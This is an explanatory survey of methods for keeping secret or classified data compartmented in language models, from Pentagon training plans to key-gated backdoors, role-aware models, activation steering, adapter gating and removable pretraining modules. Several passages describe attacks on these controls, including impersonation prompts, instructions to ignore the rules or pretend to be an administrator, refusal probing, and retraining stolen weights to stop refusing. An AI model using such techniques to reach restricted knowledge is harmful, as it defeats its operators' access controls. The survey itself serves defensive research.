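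Since then the Pentagon has disclosed less about who runs these systems. A presidential order in September told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported on 24 November that the office's website listed only two officials and that spokespeople declined to confirm who directs the Maven program. The Intercept, a news outlet, had to sue for the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Outsiders are therefore unlikely to learn which users share a model or what data it can access.

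### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing a defense official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing having AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* calls this the first known sign that large language models might be trained on such data as well as used to read it. Earlier contracts of this kind covered older computer-vision models.

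The training would take place in data centres accredited for classified projects, where staff would combine a copy of a commercial model with material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Defense Department would still own the data, and employees of the AI company could see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Before using anything classified, the department would test how well the method works on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. OpenAI and xAI were the companies most likely to take part, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

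A model trained on past cases that never became public might recognise a similar situation. An analyst who sees an unusual pattern of truck movements could ask the model what the pattern resembles without knowing which old report to search for. A model that only reads documents depends on the search finding the right ones.

These arrangements protect the data well during training. They help less afterwards, when the trained weights can reproduce parts of the data and thousands of people may be able to query them. Owning the data doesn't determine who controls the weights or whether the AI company may study them to improve its next commercial model.

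The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed that any such training has begun. Its announcements since March, including the May agreements and Mazol's remarks in September, are about putting models on classified networks, which it can do without changing the commercial weights.

### One level, many compartments

Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised the main objection to the plan in the MIT Technology Review article. As Engadget summarises it, if the whole department uses the same model, people could get information they have no clearance for, such as the names of sources that Raymond's Iraq analyst might ask for. Mehta was less worried about the public getting such information, since the trained versions would stay inside the military.

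A network for one classification level keeps out people who lack that level of clearance, but it doesn't separate the compartments within the level. Suppose a top secret network has 10,000 users and 20 compartments, and its file server lets 200 of those users read each compartment. If officials train one model on all 20 compartments and let everyone on the network use it, each compartment has 10,000 possible readers, fifty times as many, even if the air gap works perfectly.

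A leak to most of the 10,000 would do far less harm than a leak to the world, because they have all passed a background check and signed a nondisclosure agreement. But compartments exist because a few cleared people turn out to be spies or leakers. Jack Teixeira, the airman who posted classified documents on the chat service Discord in 2022 and 2023, had a top secret clearance for a job maintaining computer networks. A model trained on everything would let someone in that position ask for secrets by subject, without having to know which files to look for.

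The department could instead train the shared model only on material that everyone on the network may read, such as widely distributed reports and manuals. The model would still learn the vocabulary and the habits of good analysis. Tiwari and colleagues' results suggest that this could help a lot, since experts from neighbouring compartments supplied most of the improvement in perplexity in their tests. But the model would lack the compartmented facts, which are presumably what an analyst most wants from it. Officials would also have to check that individually harmless documents didn't reveal something sensitive in combination. Need-to-know applies outside formal compartments too, so fewer documents may qualify than it seems.

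Another possibility is to give each compartment its own full copy of the model. This limits access to the original 200 readers again, and it suits a large program with a stable staff. It works badly for an analyst cleared for three compartments, who would have three models, none of which could combine information from all three. A copy trained on all three could be used only by people with all three clearances. Each extra copy also needs computing power, which the military is short of. In September, Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, said of the demand for AI in general, "We don't have the capacity".

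The most convincing reply combines the two kinds of separation. Each classification level keeps its own network, which runs a base model that has learned no compartmented secrets. The network can't separate compartments within a level, so each compartment has its own adapter, or a library of documents that the model reads without training on them. If the adapter table contains a mistake, a top secret fact may reach the wrong person, but that person at least has a top secret clearance and works on a network with no route to the internet. Mistakes inside the level can still do harm, as the Teixeira case shows, so the operator needs to test the adapters as if there were no air gap.

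It is unclear whether the Pentagon intends anything like this. An official told German that the Pentagon wanted AI tools at all classification levels, but declined to discuss the software architecture or the timetable.

### Copies inside AI laboratories

No AI laboratory appears to have publicly described internal model copies restricted to particular project teams. The companies have said a little about restricting people and files, as in Amodei's account of how Anthropic guards its compute multipliers, but not about which employees may query models trained on particular internal notes. They may have such copies and keep quiet about them, since a list of restricted models would reveal their secret projects to competitors.

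A laboratory could make the copies more easily than most organisations, because it owns the weights and has the staff to train them. The base model is also less of a concern than one might expect, because a model doesn't learn a secret training method merely by being trained with it.

When clearances overlap, the same secrets end up in several copies. If each of the four people in the invented laboratory has a copy trained on everything they are cleared to see, the data project's secrets are in three of the four copies, because only the hardware designer lacks clearance for them. The laboratory then has to protect those secrets in three places and correct three models if the data team finds a mistake in its notes.

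Every copy also contains the laboratory's general-purpose model, which may be worth more to a thief than any one project's notes. If that model is unreleased, each additional network with a full copy is another place someone could steal it from. The laboratory can reduce this risk by keeping the base model on one heavily guarded cluster and separating only the adapters, but then the projects share a server again. A ministry that runs a copy of a commercial model loses little if a spy steals the unchanged weights, because the supplier already sells access to them, though the supplier may lose a great deal.

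## One model that unlocks knowledge for users with the right credential

Separating secrets makes it harder for a model to use them together. The invented laboratory's research director might ask whether the new chip suits the training recipe. A model trained on everything could draw on both projects. With separate adapters, the server has to combine several, and in Jayaraman and colleagues' tests, quality collapsed when more than two were active.

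Some researchers therefore train one model on all the data and try to make it answer from a compartment only when the query carries the right credential. This avoids splitting knowledge up or storing it twice. It also makes boundaries easier to move, at least in principle. If the laboratory divides its method project into two compartments, an adapter system needs two new adapters trained on re-sorted files, while a single model already has the knowledge and needs only a new rule about who may access it.

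*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also argues against filtering the answers of a model that isn't given the user's permissions. Such a model may mix public and private knowledge in every draft, so the filter would reject them all even when public knowledge was enough to answer the question. A model that is given the user's permissions can leave out the private knowledge.

### Rules in the prompt

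The simplest version needs no training because the operator writes the access rules into the prompt. An administrator changes a permission by editing that text. Jayaraman and colleagues used this approach as a baseline and found it ineffective.

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested it on a task where the right decision is always known. Their models translated questions into database queries, using 153 databases from the Spider collection and 80 from the BIRD collection. Each database had four roles, from one that could read everything to one that could read only a few harmless tables. An ordinary program worked out which questions each role could answer from the tables and columns that role was allowed to see.

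Klisura and colleagues first had a single model both judge the request and write the query. GPT-4o-mini refused 71% of the forbidden Spider questions and Llama 3.1 refused 58%. When a second model checked the query against the user's permissions, the refusal rate rose to 86% for GPT-4o-mini and 88% for Llama 3.1. Even with the checker, all four models they tested let through at least 12% of the forbidden questions on Spider. Longer and more complicated policies made every system less reliable.

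Current models are much stronger than these and would probably make fewer mistakes. But the task was also easier than most. An ordinary program could have checked each database query without error, because a query includes the names of the tables it uses, but nobody has a program that can do the same for a paragraph of advice about training methods.

### A secret key trained into the weights

Liu and colleagues train the access decision into the model. Their key is a string of ten random tokens, which an authorised user places in the system prompt, ahead of the question. They then fine-tune the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. If a question about protected knowledge comes with the key, the preferred answer is a detailed one and the rejected answer is a refusal. Without the key, the two swap places. For a question x with key λ, the training minimises

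−log σ( β log[f(y₊|λ,x) / f₀(y₊|λ,x)] − β log[f(y₋|λ,x) / f₀(y₋|λ,x)] )

Here f is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and f₀ is the probability from a fixed copy made before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer y₊ becomes more likely than it was at the start and the rejected answer y₋ becomes less likely. Security researchers call a hidden trigger like this credential a backdoor, and usually try to keep backdoors out of models.

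Liu and colleagues tested three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In one experiment, the key unlocked medical advice in general. In the other, which was closer to protecting company secrets, they trained each model on facts about 200 invented authors, which it could not have known before, and then locked the facts about 20 of them behind the key. Authorised users lost very little. With the key, Llama-3-8B scored 0.976 for overlap with the correct answers about those 20, compared with 0.983 for a model trained on the same facts without access control. General ability, measured by a standard knowledge test, fell by about a point.

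The models made the right decision on 95% to 98% of the questions about authors, but that figure overstates the protection because ten of every eleven questions in the test were ones they should answer. The published precision and recall imply that Llama-2-7B gave detailed answers to about 69 of 400 protected questions asked without the key, Llama-3-8B to about 43 and Llama-2-13B to about 5. On the medical questions, the rate of such answers was below 1%.

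Liu and colleagues also tried 30 wrong keys of various lengths and report that the models refused every protected question. This is hard to reconcile with the leaks that occurred when no key was given. Guessing the key is an unlikely attack anyway, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ keys of ten tokens. An attacker would do better to look for a way of asking that the learned refusal doesn't cover than to guess keys.

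*SudoLM* has one fixed key and two levels of access, which Liu and colleagues list as limitations. The invented laboratory would need a key for each of its four projects. Training ties the key to the knowledge, so replacing a leaked key would require retraining the model.

### Roles instead of keys

Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, control access by the user's role instead of a secret key. Their software puts the role, such as "CEO" or "IT Department Manager", in front of every query, and users cannot edit the role. They invented two organisations with 20 roles each, in which managers inherit the permissions of the people below them. For each question they wrote four training examples: two with roles that may see the answer, one with a role in the organisation that may not, and one with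 a role that doesn't exist there.

They compared three ways of using these examples. They trained small classifiers based on BERT to decide only whether to grant access, and larger language models to make the same yes-or-no decision. In a separate experiment, they trained the same language models to write the answer or a refusal directly, which is closest to a single assistant that controls access to its own knowledge.

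Because the software adds the role itself, the most important test cases are those where a user with a valid role asks for something outside that role's permissions. Models that wrote the answers themselves refused 66% to 76% of these requests on a dataset made from existing questions, and 50% to 70% on one that GPT-4.1 mini wrote. Language models that only decided whether to allow a request did somewhat better, refusing 69% to 80% and 66% to 75% respectively. Some errors may come from unclear boundaries between roles, since an algorithm sorted the existing questions into roles by similarity, but projects in a real organisation also overlap in subject.

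A user can also try to persuade the model to break its rule, for example by claiming more authority than the prefix shows. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained only to grant or deny access, made the right decision on 70% of such attempts, and on 87% after training on similar ones. The improvement suggests that operators can teach a model to resist attacks they have thought of, but it is weaker evidence that the model would resist new ones.

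Promoting an employee is easy in this design, because the software only has to send a different role. Adding a role or changing what a role may see is harder. The policy is in the training examples, so such changes would probably require more training, though Almheiri and colleagues did not study them. Retraining removes much of the flexibility that made a single model attractive.

### Adjusting the model's activations

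Two methods from 2026 leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model processes a query. Each layer of a language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the same question produces different activations under different permissions. In the middle layers, the activations for each permission form a fairly distinct cluster.

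Their method first averages the activations from a small set of labelled examples to get one "anchor" for each permission. When a query arrives, it measures how far the activations are from the user's anchor. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the method replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + α(cᵤ − h) − β Σⱼ(cⱼ − h)

where cᵤ is the user's anchor and the cⱼ are the anchors of the permissions the user lacks. The first correction pulls the activation towards permitted territory and the second pushes it slightly away from everything else. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02. With five departments, four of them closed to the user, the new activation is 0.48h + 0.6cᵤ − 0.02Σⱼcⱼ, so the user's anchor counts for more than the original activation. Adding a permission takes a new anchor, new thresholds and no training.

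The tests used three models of seven or eight billion parameters and 11,000 synthetic questions about a company with five departments. Restricted terms were rare in the answers even when the model had no access rules, at 2.5% to 4.7% by the paper's measure, and the method reduced this to under 1%. The comparison is clearer for attacks in which the user impersonated another role, which succeeded about 90% of the time with no rules and about 9% with the method. Responses took 10% to 25% longer with the method.

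Several of the same researchers developed *Permit*, which does use some training. They compared activations with and without a permission in the prompt and found that the differences lie mostly along a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 directions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of the variation. *Permit* learns a matrix R that picks out a small set of such directions, so that z = Rh is a short summary of the part of the activation that depends on permissions. For each permission it also learns a small correction, z′ = Wz + b, and then applies

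h′ = h + αRᵀ(z′ − z)

The components of h outside those directions don't change, which should protect the model's general abilities. The extra parameters are about 0.002% of the model.

The test used medical, financial, logistics and personnel documents from a healthcare system, with four levels of access for each kind. *Permit* can therefore give different answers from the same document to users with different levels of access, which an adapter system can do only with a separately edited dataset for each level. With Llama-3.1-8B, its answers to authorised users were about as accurate as when the access rules were written in the prompt, and with Qwen2.5-7B they were far more accurate.

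| Test | Model | No access rules | Rules in the prompt | Adjusted activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation attacks that succeeded (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | 90.3% | 27.8% | 9.3% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 27.8% | 10.1% |
| | Gemma-7B | 89.4% | 31.0% | 8.4% |
| Answers that leaked restricted information (*Permit*) | Llama-3.1-8B | 96.8% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 97.0% | 42.2% | 2.5% |

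The rows for *Permit* give results without an attack. *Permit* also reports 1.0% leakage when added prompts told Llama to ignore the rules or pretend the user was an administrator, compared with 14.0% for rules in the prompt.

Adjusting activations therefore works much better than instructions alone. But neither experiment trained the model on the secrets. In the *Permit* test, the restricted record was in the model's input, and Zhang and colleagues mostly tested whether an answer stayed within one department's business. It is still unclear whether the same adjustments can hold back facts that a model has memorised. Zhang and colleagues also expect problems when permissions legitimately overlap. They tested only single questions, but a user could collect a secret in pieces over a long conversation.

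### The secret is still in the running model

In all these designs, the model that answers an uncleared user has the secret in its weights or its input, so safety depends on the model reliably behaving as its designers intended. When a server instead checks permissions outside the model and leaves out an adapter or removes a module, the model cannot reveal what that adapter or module contained, however it behaves.

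Jayaraman and colleagues argue that access control is absolute, so a method that usually works isn't good enough. If each attack has a 9% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 61% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who learns from failures may do better than 61%. An insider with a company login can easily make ten attempts in an afternoon.

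Even a model that always refused correctly would not provide noninterference, because the secret data helped shape the weights behind every answer. Refusals can also reveal information. Suppose the data researcher asks about Heron, the code name from the chip files, and the model refuses, but when the researcher asks about a made-up name, the model replies that it doesn't recognise it. The researcher has learned that Heron is real and secret. Someone who steals the weights can learn more, because the weights contain knowledge from all four projects and the thief can retrain the copy until it stops refusing.

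Better training and stronger models will probably reduce the failure rate, and some organisations can tolerate a few failures, such as a sales team occasionally seeing a draft marketing budget. *Permit* says that its method offers no formal guarantee and should strengthen existing access controls, not replace them. The method seems best suited to grading the detail of answers within a compartment, where a mistake tells a cleared person too much. A failure rate of one in a hundred is far too high for the boundary that keeps the training recipe from the rest of the laboratory.

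### A learned gate that reads a key

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* describes LOCKET, a system that falls between the two approaches. LOCKET stores its knowledge in separate LoRA adapters on a frozen base model, so an adapter that isn't running cannot contribute to an answer. But a small neural network decides which adapter runs, whereas the designs with outside checks use ordinary server code for this.

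The key is a string of 20 random letters and digits. The organisation adds it as a single new token to its private tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. The public version doesn't contain it. A hash of the key determines the numbers that represent it inside the model, and those numbers never change during training.

An authorised query begins with the key. LOCKET first runs the query through the base model with no adapter, and the gate reads the activation at the key's position. The gate gives each adapter a probability and picks the most probable one, so only one adapter runs. LOCKET then removes the key and generates the answer with that adapter. If the key is wrong or missing, the gate should choose a "defended" adapter, trained on masked text or with differential privacy.

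The position of the key matters because these models process text from left to right. The activation at the first position depends only on the key and the marker that opens the text, so nothing the user writes later in the prompt can change the gate's output. This follows from the model's structure and does not depend on how well the gate was trained.

But the structure doesn't determine which first tokens the gate accepts. The gate learned this from 24,030 artificial prompts, and a mistake could let an ordinary word act as a key. LOCKET therefore tested all 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary of Llama-3.2-1B, and only the real key selected the unmasked adapter. It also tested 3,922 prompts with correct, altered and misplaced keys, and the gate chose the intended adapter every time. This is good evidence that this gate is accurate, and LOCKET recommends the full vocabulary check for every new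 one. It did not test attackers who adapt their attempts over many turns or try to recover the key from the model's behaviour.

Information can leak even when the right adapter is chosen. Tests of LOCKET used five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on Enron emails, European human rights cases and Yelp reviews. In one attack on the court cases, the attacker had to pick the real name from 50 candidates, so a blind guess would be right 2% of the time. The attack succeeded 23% to 66% of the time with the key, depending on the model, and 5% to 12% of the time without it. In another test, 15,000 generated texts revealed 46 pieces of personal information with the key and 3 without it.

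The masked adapter also partly revealed which documents it was trained on. In a membership inference test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, an attacker without the key scored 0.63. With differential privacy in place of masking, the score fell to 0.50. Users with the key got much better predictions, with a perplexity of 5.9 on the court cases, compared with 11.0 for everyone else.

These results fit LOCKET's purpose of hiding personal details while letting everyone use the rest of a document. For compartmented secrets, the defended adapter is a risk because a masked training recipe may still work. The laboratory could instead make the bare base model the fallback, so that uncleared users receive nothing derived from the secret files.

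The gate avoids the leak that Tiwari and colleagues warned about, because its training prompts contain no secret data. It adds under 4% to the total response time. But it has no clear advantage over a table in ordinary software that matches keys to adapters, which would be exact and would not need testing against the whole vocabulary. LOCKET says that conventional permission checks can run in front of its gate, and an operator who already has those checks could also use them to choose the adapter.

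### Replacing a stolen key

Anyone who obtains a valid key gets the unmasked adapter's answers until the organisation cancels it. To cancel a key, the operator replaces its token and the token's numerical representation, then briefly trains the gate to recognise the new key. The base model and adapters don't change, so the replacement doesn't require access to the secret files. This is a clear improvement on *SudoLM*, which spreads the key's effect through the same weights as the knowledge.

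LOCKET describes this procedure but reports no test of it. A retrained gate is a new classifier, so the operator should repeat the vocabulary check and confirm the old key no longer works. If a whole project shares one key, every member needs the replacement at the same time. An operator can avoid that by keeping the keys on the server and adding the right one after each user logs in, which also means users have no key to lose. The login system then determines who has access, and the gate only enforces that.

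## Removable modules built in during pretraining

The surest way to keep a compartment out of a running model is to never train the model on it, so *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* treats data filtering as the gold standard. With this method, the developer trains a separate model from scratch for each group of users and leaves out the data that group may not see. Five groups need five pretraining runs, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

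A cheaper approach is to pretrain once on unrestricted text and add an adapter for each restricted subject. But an adapter may be too small to hold a subject that a model would normally learn from a large amount of pretraining text. In a paper published in July 2026, the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, proposed building removable parts into the model before pretraining starts. The method is intended mainly for dangerous knowledge, such as virology that could help make a vaccine or a weapon, and secondarily for company secrets. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, none of its production models use the method, and perhaps none ever will.

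### How GRAM trains its modules

The method is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer of an ordinary language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes each position separately. GRAM adds a small extra MLP to every layer for each restricted subject. The original MLP is the core, and the small ones are auxiliary modules. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are switched on:

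h′ = E₁(h) + Σᵢ mᵢEᵢ(h)

Here h is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, and mᵢ is 1 if auxiliary module i is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the label on each batch of text determines the values of mᵢ, and there is no learned gate.

On a batch of general text, the core runs and training updates it. One randomly chosen module also runs and is updated with a probability called core robustness, which trains the core to work with modules on or off. On a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module predict the text together. Training always updates the virology module, but updates the rest of the model, including the attention parts, only with a probability called auxiliary spread. A third setting controls how often batches from each restricted subject appear.

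After training, the operator switches the virology module off for all users except those with clearance. The operator can also delete the module before sharing the model outside the organization.

### The compute ratio

The researchers report performance as a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record its prediction error on each subject during training. Suppose this baseline trains for 10,000 steps. If a model without its virology module predicts virology text as well as the baseline did at step 6,000, its compute ratio on virology is 0.6. A model with a ratio of 1 predicts as well as the finished baseline, and a higher ratio means it predicts better.

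A ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model has learned 60% of virology, because much of a virology paper is ordinary scientific English that any model can learn elsewhere. The ratio also compares each model only with a baseline of its own size. Bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, according to the researchers' blog post on *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*.

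### Children's stories, viruses and Lisp

The first experiment used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. The model had 26 million parameters and a module for each of four topics, including alien encounters. The comparison included MaxEnt, an unlearning method that tries to remove a topic after training, and LoRA adapters on a filtered base model.

| Method | General topics | Restricted topics, access on | Restricted topics, removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
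|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Removed topics still score 0.77 because a story about aliens is mostly like any other children's story. The difference is easier to see in the samples. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel hears a whirring sound outside his home before dawn. In GRAM's continuation, he meets a small glowing alien when the alien module is on and finds tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

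In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a now-rare programming language that stood in for a company's private codebase. GRAM roughly matched data filtering on general text, on subjects it kept and on subjects it removed. Filtering needed a separate run for each of five versions of the model, one with no restricted subject and one for each of the four, so GRAM required a fifth as much training.

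Four modules allow 16 combinations, and data filtering would require a separate training run for each. GRAM's virology performance held steady with all four modules on, although they had never all been on together during training. Adding four LoRA adapters together lowered performance on every subject.

The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size, and the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general language from any text, while larger ones also learn subject-specific content, which a filtered model misses. The trend is encouraging, but the two largest sizes had only one run each. GRAM also did better than expected on virology at 5 billion parameters, apparently because the researchers had changed how they accumulated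 updates without adjusting another setting.

These figures all measure how well a model predicts text, so they don't show whether a particular fact has been removed. The researchers also haven't tested the modules after the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. That training could mix the subjects together again.

### Recovering a removed subject

The researchers tested whether knowledge of a subject was gone by fine-tuning each 800-million-parameter model on about half a million tokens of text about it. The GRAM, LoRA and filtered models resisted this fine-tuning about equally well, while the unlearned model recovered most of what it had lost. An attacker with much more data could partly teach the subject even to a filtered model.

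This test is harsher than what most compartments would face, because virology papers are public and an attacker can collect them. The data researcher at the invented laboratory has no chip files to fine-tune on, and anyone who had them would hardly need the model. Under a LessWrong post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, the developers of GRAM, a reader asked whether removal would still be useful once models can work out missing knowledge from documents in the prompt. A reply argued that it would, partly because the developer could monitor those documents. This is also less of a problem for the chip project, because an outsider has no similarly useful documents to put in the prompt.

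### When half the labels are missing

Filtering depends on the quality of the labels. To test this, the researchers removed half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general, so the core learned the restricted subjects from it. GRAM ran and updated every part of the model on unlabelled text. After removal, its compute ratio on restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA.

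The likely explanation is an effect called absorption. Once the virology module begins to specialise, it contributes most to predictions about viruses, so an unlabelled virology paper changes it more than it changes the core. This could help with misfiled documents, but the experiment removed labels at random. Labelling mistakes in an office tend to cluster, as when a team forgets to mark an entire folder, and the module may not have been trained on anything else like that folder.

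*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) had already studied absorption with a forerunner of GRAM. Both methods build on gradient routing, a 2024 technique that controls which parts of a network learn from which data. The original version of gradient routing blocked the learning signal partway through the network, which disturbed other parts and still let some knowledge through. The forerunner instead computes the updates as usual and discards those that would write restricted knowledge into general weights.

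Researchers trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved 1 of every 32 attention heads and 64 of every 4,096 neurons for biology. They then deleted the reserved part and compared the model with others that were trained on filtered data and did equally well on other subjects. The model with the deleted part was worse at biology than one trained without the biology articles, and even worse than one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. Articles on other subjects contain some biology, and the reserved part had absorbed it. The method's overhead was equivalent to about 5% of the training computation. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the knowledge, compared with 13 million for a model that had gone through unlearning.

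Shilov and colleagues also measured how much knowledge escapes absorption. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The general weights learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Larger models leaked less. Leakage this small may be negligible for a language or a science. But a secret training method might be a single equation, and an average over a whole subject doesn't show whether the general weights learned it.

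### The core learns restricted knowledge too

GRAM's settings create a more serious problem for keeping secrets. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, auxiliary spread was 0.5, so half of the restricted batches also updated the core that every user runs. Uncleared users' outputs therefore depended partly on restricted data, which rules out noninterference.

In tests on the stories, raising auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 increased scores on restricted topics from 0.88 to 1.04 with their modules on, and from 0.69 to 0.89 with them removed. The core's learning thus improved the model's performance on these topics, but left more restricted knowledge behind after removal. That may be acceptable for virology, where the aim is to make misuse harder, but it isn't for a compartment, so the laboratory would have to set auxiliary spread to 0.

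Even this isn't quite enough for noninterference, because core robustness sometimes switches on a random module while the core learns from general text. The module's weights came from restricted data, and they affect what the core learns in that step. An operator who wants noninterference has to set the probability of switching on a module to 0 too. When the researchers changed only that setting, the core scored 0.98 on its own but only 0.87 with a module on. They varied one setting at a time, so the scores with both at 0 are unknown. With both at 0, the core would learn exactly what a filtered model learns from the same general text, and each module would be much like an adapter trained at the same time.

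### How much an adapter can hold

GRAM's experiments don't show that adapters are too small, although the argument for GRAM rests partly on that claim. LoRA matched GRAM in the 800-million-parameter test when all the labels were present. Each adapter had 49.2 million parameters and only about 40 million tokens of text to learn from. The researchers acknowledge that so little data favoured LoRA, but the GRAM modules were the same size as the adapters. In a separate test, they used LoRA adapters as GRAM modules and added small MLPs after pretraining. The results depended on the training method and hardly at all on whether the added part was an adapter or an MLP. If an adapter is too small for a subject, an isolated GRAM module of the same size probably is too. GRAM has extra room mainly when the core also learns the subject, which a compartment has to prevent.

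Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured directly how much adapters can store in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*. They trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each sequence carries 704 bits and has no pattern, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. Adapters on a small model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 when all the model's weights were trained. Adapters on the MLP blocks stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on the attention blocks.

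Tan and colleagues estimate that, at 2 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 10 megabytes of random data. This is an extrapolation, since they didn't test models larger than 1.5 billion parameters. By the same rule, each adapter in the GRAM comparison could hold about 12 megabytes, or 2.5 bits for every token it trained on. That is a lot, because ordinary text is far more predictable than random tokens and so takes fewer bits to store.

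Adapters in normal use recall much less than this. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for models of 8 billion parameters on invented names and phone numbers. Adapters of higher rank stored more, but a single adapter could not reliably learn a phone book of 64,000 tokens, which is well under a megabyte of text. Several small adapters with the same total number of parameters did much better, provided the system always picked the right one. When Back and colleagues used an ordinary similarity search to pick adapters for questions about 15 research papers, this advantage could disappear, and the small adapters sometimes did worse than one adapter trained on everything.

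How an operator prepares the data may matter more than how much room the adapter has. Back and colleagues more than doubled a Llama model's score on questions about the papers by adding generated questions and answers, summaries and rewritten versions to the original text. Tan and colleagues found something similar with secret eight-digit numbers hidden in a fine-tuning set. After three passes, the adapter had stored only 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in a number that appeared once, but 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. If the method team's notes mention the crucial setting only once, the adapter may not learn it even if it has room.

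A well-prepared adapter, or a few of them, should therefore be large enough for one project's notes. Doubts about capacity are more reasonable for a broad field with billions of tokens of text. Research on fine-tuning in general is divided. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning, and a 2025 study that found LoRA does as well if it covers enough layers and has enough capacity for the data.

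### Experts that data owners train themselves

A compartment can have a much larger module without the developer pretraining on the compartment's secrets. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes such a design from Ai2, a non-profit research institute, for organisations such as hospitals that want to contribute to a shared model but can't hand over their data.

Ai2 first trains a model of 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text. A data owner copies the model's MLP blocks to make an "expert", then trains it alongside the frozen public model so that it learns to work with the original blocks. The gate has one row of numbers for each expert, and the owner trains only its own expert's row. The owner sends the finished expert and row to Ai2, which combines all the owners' experts and rows into one model without further training. Removing an expert and its row removes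 everything that owner's data contributed.

The largest version combined the public model with seven experts of about 4 billion parameters each, trained on sets such as news, mathematics and Reddit posts. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. A smaller version with three added experts scored 47.8. A model trained on all the same data together scored 51.5 with twice the computation and 46.3 with the same computation, so keeping the data separate reduced performance little, if at all. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks.

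One optional step weakens the separation. After joining the experts, Ai2 can improve the gate by training it on public documents that resemble each owner's private data. Choosing those documents requires a classifier trained on the private data, so the selection carries some information about that data. The step added only about one point to the average score, and an operator with sensitive data could skip it.

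The experts can also reproduce some of their training text. Given the first 32 tokens of documents from the mathematics set, the joined model produced a close match for 0.7% of them, while the public model, which was not trained on the set, did so for 0.1%. Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to train with differential privacy.

### Secrets that arrive after pretraining

The main difficulty with GRAM for an AI laboratory is that research secrets mostly appear after the base model has been trained, and they can change every week. If the method team discovers a better recipe in March, a GRAM module can't include it until the next pretraining run, and by then the team may have dropped it. The laboratory could freeze the core and keep training the module on new notes, but that would effectively be adapter training.

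Pretraining with GRAM also puts all the secrets in one place, so the people who run it need clearance for all four projects or very strict controls on what they can see. FlexOlmo avoids this because each owner trains separately. Owners can also add new experts at any time. But Ai2 trained each expert on 50 billion tokens, far more than any project's notes are likely to contain. An adapter suits a small, changing collection better.

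*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), published in October, introduces REX, a newer method that doesn't require pretraining from scratch. It is designed for mixture-of-experts models that have already absorbed dangerous knowledge. REX copies the experts that the model uses most for dangerous text relative to general text, and weakens the originals. In further training, dangerous text updates only the copies and general text updates only the originals, so the dangerous knowledge gradually moves into the copies. The developer then deletes the copies and uses a light round of unlearning to remove what remains.

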